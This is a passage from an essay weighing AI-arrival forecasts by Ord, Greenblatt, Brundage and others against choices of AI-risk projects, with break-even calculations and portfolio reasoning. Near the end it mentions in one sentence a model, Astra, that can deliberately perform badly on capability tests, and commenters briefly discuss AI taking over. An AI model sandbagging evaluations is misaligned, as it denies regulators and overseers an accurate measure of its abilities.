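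Ord warns that this uncertainty doesn't entitle a government minister to assume whichever arrival date for transformative AI is convenient, just as a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. The minister can't wait for better evidence either, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here.

### What Ord would change

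Ord thinks companies, training methods and chip-making could all change by 2035. He also imagines that China may have invaded Taiwan by then and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, and public feeling about AI could be strong enough that legislatures pass laws they would not consider today. People who warn about AI catastrophes may have lost influence because so many years have passed without the transformation they talked about.

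Ord therefore thinks that people who take later dates seriously should be:

1. more open to approaches that wouldn't work in today's world;
2. less enthusiastic about approaches fitted to the details of today's world;
3. less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now controls companies and governments;
4. less willing to say things that will discredit them if AI takes a long time;
5. less occupied with daily news about AI and who is ahead.

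The advice about values and credibility concerns damage that lasts after a prediction proves wrong. An advocate who tells a minister that AI will transform the world by 2028 may get a quick meeting, but if it doesn't, a colleague who needs that minister's trust in 2031 could struggle to get it. The advice about news is hard to combine with tailored work, because anyone who has fitted a project to one company needs to know whether that company still matters.

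### The case for slow work

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government department. Most of these do less good than quicker projects over three years, but some do far more over ten.

Ord's example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and become influential. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another, but he now believes he gave that worry too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for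 the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*), Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, but said that one with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would still easily be worth doing. Slow projects can also do some good before they finish. A doctoral student can organise other students long before she finishes her doctorate.

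Ord's examples of large multipliers come from experience. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them.

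These are successes chosen with hindsight, and most new organisations don't recruit 10,000 members. Suppose one attempt in 50 does 100 times as much good as the quick alternative and the other 49 do nothing. The average attempt is then only twice as good, and a 50% chance of finishing too late would remove that advantage. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for people with a particular reason to expect success, such as a rare opportunity or an unusual skill.

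Some results may need years of thought, no matter how many people work on them. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they had destroyed bombers. Someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the problem.

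### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points in a comment on the essay, but he thinks most people, or at least those who supply most of the field's skilled work, should focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early. He put the chance that AI automates all AI research and development at "maybe 25%" within two and a half years and 50% within five. Counted from March 2026, that means by about September 2028 and March 2031.

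He argues that work aimed at an early arrival has more leverage, partly because fewer people have time to do it. Such work is also easier to target, because less will have changed by then. He also thinks the early scenarios are more dangerous, and that most kinds of work do more good where the danger is greater. And he expects people to think more clearly about a near, concrete future than about a distant one.

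Greenblatt doesn't move his forecast far towards other experts' views. He says giving them more weight would make his forecast a bit wider, with a later median. He usually states numbers closer to his own judgement so that people don't defer to opinions that were themselves based on deference. The counterargument he finds most sympathetic is that much of the field should be improving the future in ways beyond preventing a takeover, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but is very uncertain.

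By July, Ord accepted much of this. He told Wiblin that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He objected to advising everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. So he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how likely AI is to arrive early and what happens to the work if it arrives late. Greenblatt expects most work aimed at an early arrival to transfer well to later ones and rarely do much harm. He thinks work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

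### Does the work transfer?

Greenblatt gives no examples in his comment, but several events support him. Training on human preferences carried over from simulated robots to chatbots, and the expertise of the US government's model testers stayed useful under two presidents. A researcher whose technique stops working still has her skills and colleagues and can start on something else.

Policy work offers clearer examples of poor transfer. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, sorted policies by whether people would regret them if powerful AI came late. He had so far advocated only measures that would help on any timeline, such as outside testing of models, better security at the leading developers and government monitoring of AI's economic effects. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027.

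The stronger measures he considered could all backfire:

| Measure | Possible cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Work becomes slow and unpleasant, and companies may later abandon the precautions |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | Development slows, and companies and politicians may turn against regulation |
| Dramatic warnings about a specific misuse | Policymakers stop listening if it doesn't happen, and some people may copy the idea |

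Clark saw the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 as a preview of such a backlash. The 2024 backlash faded enough for California to pass a weaker law a year later, but a lost reputation may take longer to recover.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay raised a more serious possible harm. The reader argued that Anthropic and other companies say they should get to the frontier and make it safe because AI could come soon, and that they then push the frontier forward. If that is right, believing that AI will come soon can help make it come soon. Another reader answered that Greenblatt's advice wasn't addressed to company staff. But people outside the companies also decide whether to fund or support them, so the objection applies to some of the work he might recommend.

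Evidence about the opposite kind of transfer is mixed. The theory of idealised agents has so far contributed little to making language models safe, which fits Greenblatt's view. AI governance fits it less well. People began building that field when most experts thought advanced AI was decades away, and governments could hire from it soon after ChatGPT appeared. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that slow work will have been useful even though AI came early. But the field had a ten-year start, and one founded today would have only two years to grow by then.

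So Greenblatt's claim seems fairly strong for technical research, where people can recover from a mistake, and weaker for political work that uses up trust or goodwill.

### Brundage on whether dates matter

In 2022 Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that most useful actions don't depend much on when AGI comes. On any timeline, he wanted better risk assessment, more coordination between developers, competent people in companies and governments, and a start on serious regulation. He accepted that AGI in one year would call for different actions from AGI in 100 years, but he rarely thought the choice of timeline mattered within a more reasonable range.

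Brundage also doubted that advance knowledge helps as much as people expect. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, partly because they knew what developers were working on. This didn't help them prepare much, because people still had to examine each system when it appeared and persuade others who had ignored the earlier forecasts. His experience suggests that having capable people in the right places may be more useful than having a detailed plan.

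A commenter replied that the date of AGI matters a great deal for expensive or slow projects. If the median date is 20 years away, a technology that needs 30 years to take effect will probably come too late, so it loses more than half its value. If a result is useful only when AGI comes within ten years, doubling the chance that it does doubles what a funder should be willing to pay. Brundage agreed that some very large funding decisions could be more sensitive to dates than the policy work he had in mind.

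Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. He didn't withdraw his view that many of the right policies are the same on most timelines, but he now thought forecasts were more important for persuading people to adopt those policies.

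Two months later, Brundage went further in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, calling it almost certain that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain would arrive within a few years. He wrote that anyone who could improve AI governance should do so immediately or within months, rather than plan for an impact several years away. This advice does depend on the predicted date, because someone who shared Ord's median would have much less reason to abandon a slow project.

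Brundage wanted comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025, and the country still doesn't have it. People who followed his advice could have worked on the California and New York laws that passed that year, although he considers both badly watered down. A student who ignored him and began a two-year policy degree in early 2025 would graduate just as a new Congress takes office.

### High-variance bets on one date

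In a 2022 comment on *AGI Timelines in Governance*, alexrjl objected to planning as though a median forecast were a known date. Campos had suggested that the best strategies if AI arrives early would be riskier than usual. Alexrjl was "extremely worried" by such bets, which offer a large gain in one scenario but carry a high chance of failure or harm. They tend to look good only to someone overconfident about when AI will come.

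The commenter also thought that moving a median by two years should change other probabilities by only a few percentage points. For example, if the chance of arrival is the same every year, moving the median from 10 years away to 12 lowers the chance of arrival within five years from 29% to 25%. Two people with these forecasts should rarely need different plans.

Now suppose a public stunt would do 10 units of good if AI came within five years, and 12 units of harm otherwise because it would discredit the people behind it. Someone whose median is five years away, and who treats that as the date, expects to gain 10. But a median means only a 50% chance, so the expected result is

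0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1.

Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates. Although he expected AGI fairly soon, he wanted them to support safety work in China in case AGI came late. But he thought individuals and even organisations couldn't realistically plan for every date, and should aim to have solved their part of the problem by a particular year. He also defended some risk-taking, because he thought people in AI governance were too cautious. Funders with little time, for instance, may have to support a fairly good project now instead of waiting a couple of years for better founders.

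Campos's reply mainly defends having a deadline, which is different from taking a harmful gamble. A researcher who aims to finish by 2029 loses little if AI comes later, whereas the people behind the failed stunt have made later work harder for everyone.

### The break-even point

Invented values show how much the choice depends on the forecast. Suppose a tailored project is worth 10 if AI comes soon and 2 otherwise, while a broad project is worth 5 either way. If *p* is the chance of AI coming soon, the two are equally good when

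10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 5,

which gives *p* = 0.375. Above 37.5%, the tailored project is better. The table applies these values to forecasts from people on different sides of the argument.

| Forecast | Chance of "soon" | Tailored project | Broad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: transformative AI within five years | 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| Greenblatt: AI does all AI research within two and a half years | 25% | 4.0 | 5 |
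| Greenblatt: the same within five years | 50% | 6.0 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo's group, November 2026: AI better than top experts before 2028 | 35% to 65% | 4.8 to 7.2 | 5 |

On Greenblatt's forecast, a tailored project is worse than the broad one if the details it relies on are likely to change within two and a half years, and better if they are likely to last five, so the break-even point lies between his two figures. "Soon" therefore has to mean "before the details this project relies on have changed", which is a shorter period for a lobbyist than for someone studying language models.

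The forecasts also concern different events. AI could become able to do all AI research before it became transformative in Ord's sense. If the first happened in late 2030 and the second in 2032, that future would count toward Greenblatt's 50% but not Ord's 20%. Greenblatt and Ord therefore disagree by less than the gap between their forecasts, but working out how much less would require a forecast of the delay between the two events.

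Ord's examples of transformative AI might not arrive together. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay expected AI to make half of all people unemployable, and to double technological progress, years before it could take over. Another replied that with so much capable AI in the world, AI systems would already be improving extremely fast, so they would soon be able to take over. The first commenter then became less sure. Ord accepted that his definition was vague, but said that with a precise one he would also have to forecast how the measurable event relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

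The value of tailored work if AI comes late matters as much as when AI comes. If that value is *t* and the other values stay the same, the break-even chance is (5 − *t*)/(10 − *t*).

| Value of the tailored project if AI comes late | Break-even chance of "soon" |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −5 | 67% |

If Greenblatt is right that work transfers well, *t* might be 4, and the tailored project would be better even on Ord's forecast. If a wrong guess does lasting harm, even Greenblatt's five-year figure isn't high enough. A safety researcher could reasonably take Greenblatt's advice while a political campaigner took Ord's, without either having to decide when AI will arrive.

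### Making a project depend on less

People can often change a project so that it relies on fewer details. Someone writing safety rules for one company could instead write a standard for any large developer. Suppose the company's rules are worth 10 if it is still among the leaders and nothing otherwise, while the general standard is worth 7 whoever leads. The company's rules are then better only if its chance of staying among the leaders is above 70%. The record since 2019 suggests that the chance for one of today's leaders is above 70% over two years but not over nine, so the general standard is better only for the longer period.

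A general standard has to be less detailed, because developers have different safety teams and different ways of approving a release, and it usually takes longer to agree. It also needs people to apply it. Early in 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage explained that there weren't enough qualified auditors to check hundreds of companies rigorously for every risk. He wanted them to concentrate on the few dozen most capable companies, or even fewer, and on a narrow set of the worst dangers. He conceded that the 70th most capable company might also pose significant risks within a year or so.

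Brundage now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing. In an April 2026 conversation, he and Rozenshtein discussed AVERI's proposal to audit the organisations that build AI instead of individual models (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*). An audit of how a company makes safety decisions could stay relevant after the company replaces its models, whereas a test designed for one model may not. But good procedures don't guarantee that a particular model is safe, so an auditor who looked only at the company could miss a dangerous ability in one of its models.

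Rules also need not depend on a training method. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules could cover dangerous models that a threshold for training computation would miss. But regulators would have to measure what models can do, which is harder than counting the operations used in training, especially with models such as Astra, which can deliberately do badly on a test.

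In government, an adviser can brief an office's permanent staff instead of the current office-holder. The staff may still be there after the next election and can explain the subject to a new minister or agency head, but they can't make the decision themselves. When Trump postponed his order on AI in May 2026, support from career officials could not have replaced his signature. The adviser therefore needs to brief the office-holder about a decision due next month. For one that may come in three years, the staff are probably the better audience, although a new administration can dismiss or ignore them.

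Costly measures can take effect after a particular event instead of on a set date. A legislature could require outside testing only after some model passes a set level of ability. If progress is slow, this would avoid many of the costs that Clark feared. But building a testing system takes time, so the legislature would have to pay for staff and equipment before it knew whether it needed them. It might also set the level too high and act too late.

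### Why a group can spread its bets

Most kinds of work take years to become good at, so someone who spends half her time advising the present administration and half training future researchers may do neither well. A community doesn't have this problem, because different people can prepare for different dates. Ord told Wiblin that a town near a volcano needs both an evacuation plan, in case it erupts within a year, and earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is more time.

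A group also has a reason to divide its work between scenarios that an individual lacks, because the first few people to prepare for a scenario usually do more good than those who join later. Suppose 100 people divide themselves between two scenarios, each person's work helps in only one, and returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. If success is equally valuable in both, the best division is proportional to the scenarios' probabilities. That means 20 people should prepare for an early arrival and 80 for a later one under Ord's five-year forecast, or 50 for each under Greenblatt's.

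The break-even rule would give a different result if all 100 people used it separately. At a 40% chance of "soon" they would all choose the tailored project, and at 35% none of them would. The values 10, 2 and 5 are fixed in the rule, but they should fall as each kind of work becomes crowded. A person choosing a project therefore needs to know what others are doing as well as when AI might arrive.

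Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives early, while people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against it and begun to bet on it. One commenter disagreed about the people working on AI risk, because he had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon, and he thought too few people were trying to delay AI. Ord said he wasn't sure how the field divides its effort, and Delaney has suggested measuring this. Until somebody does, funders can't tell which arrival dates too few people are preparing for, and will have to judge from the proposals they receive.
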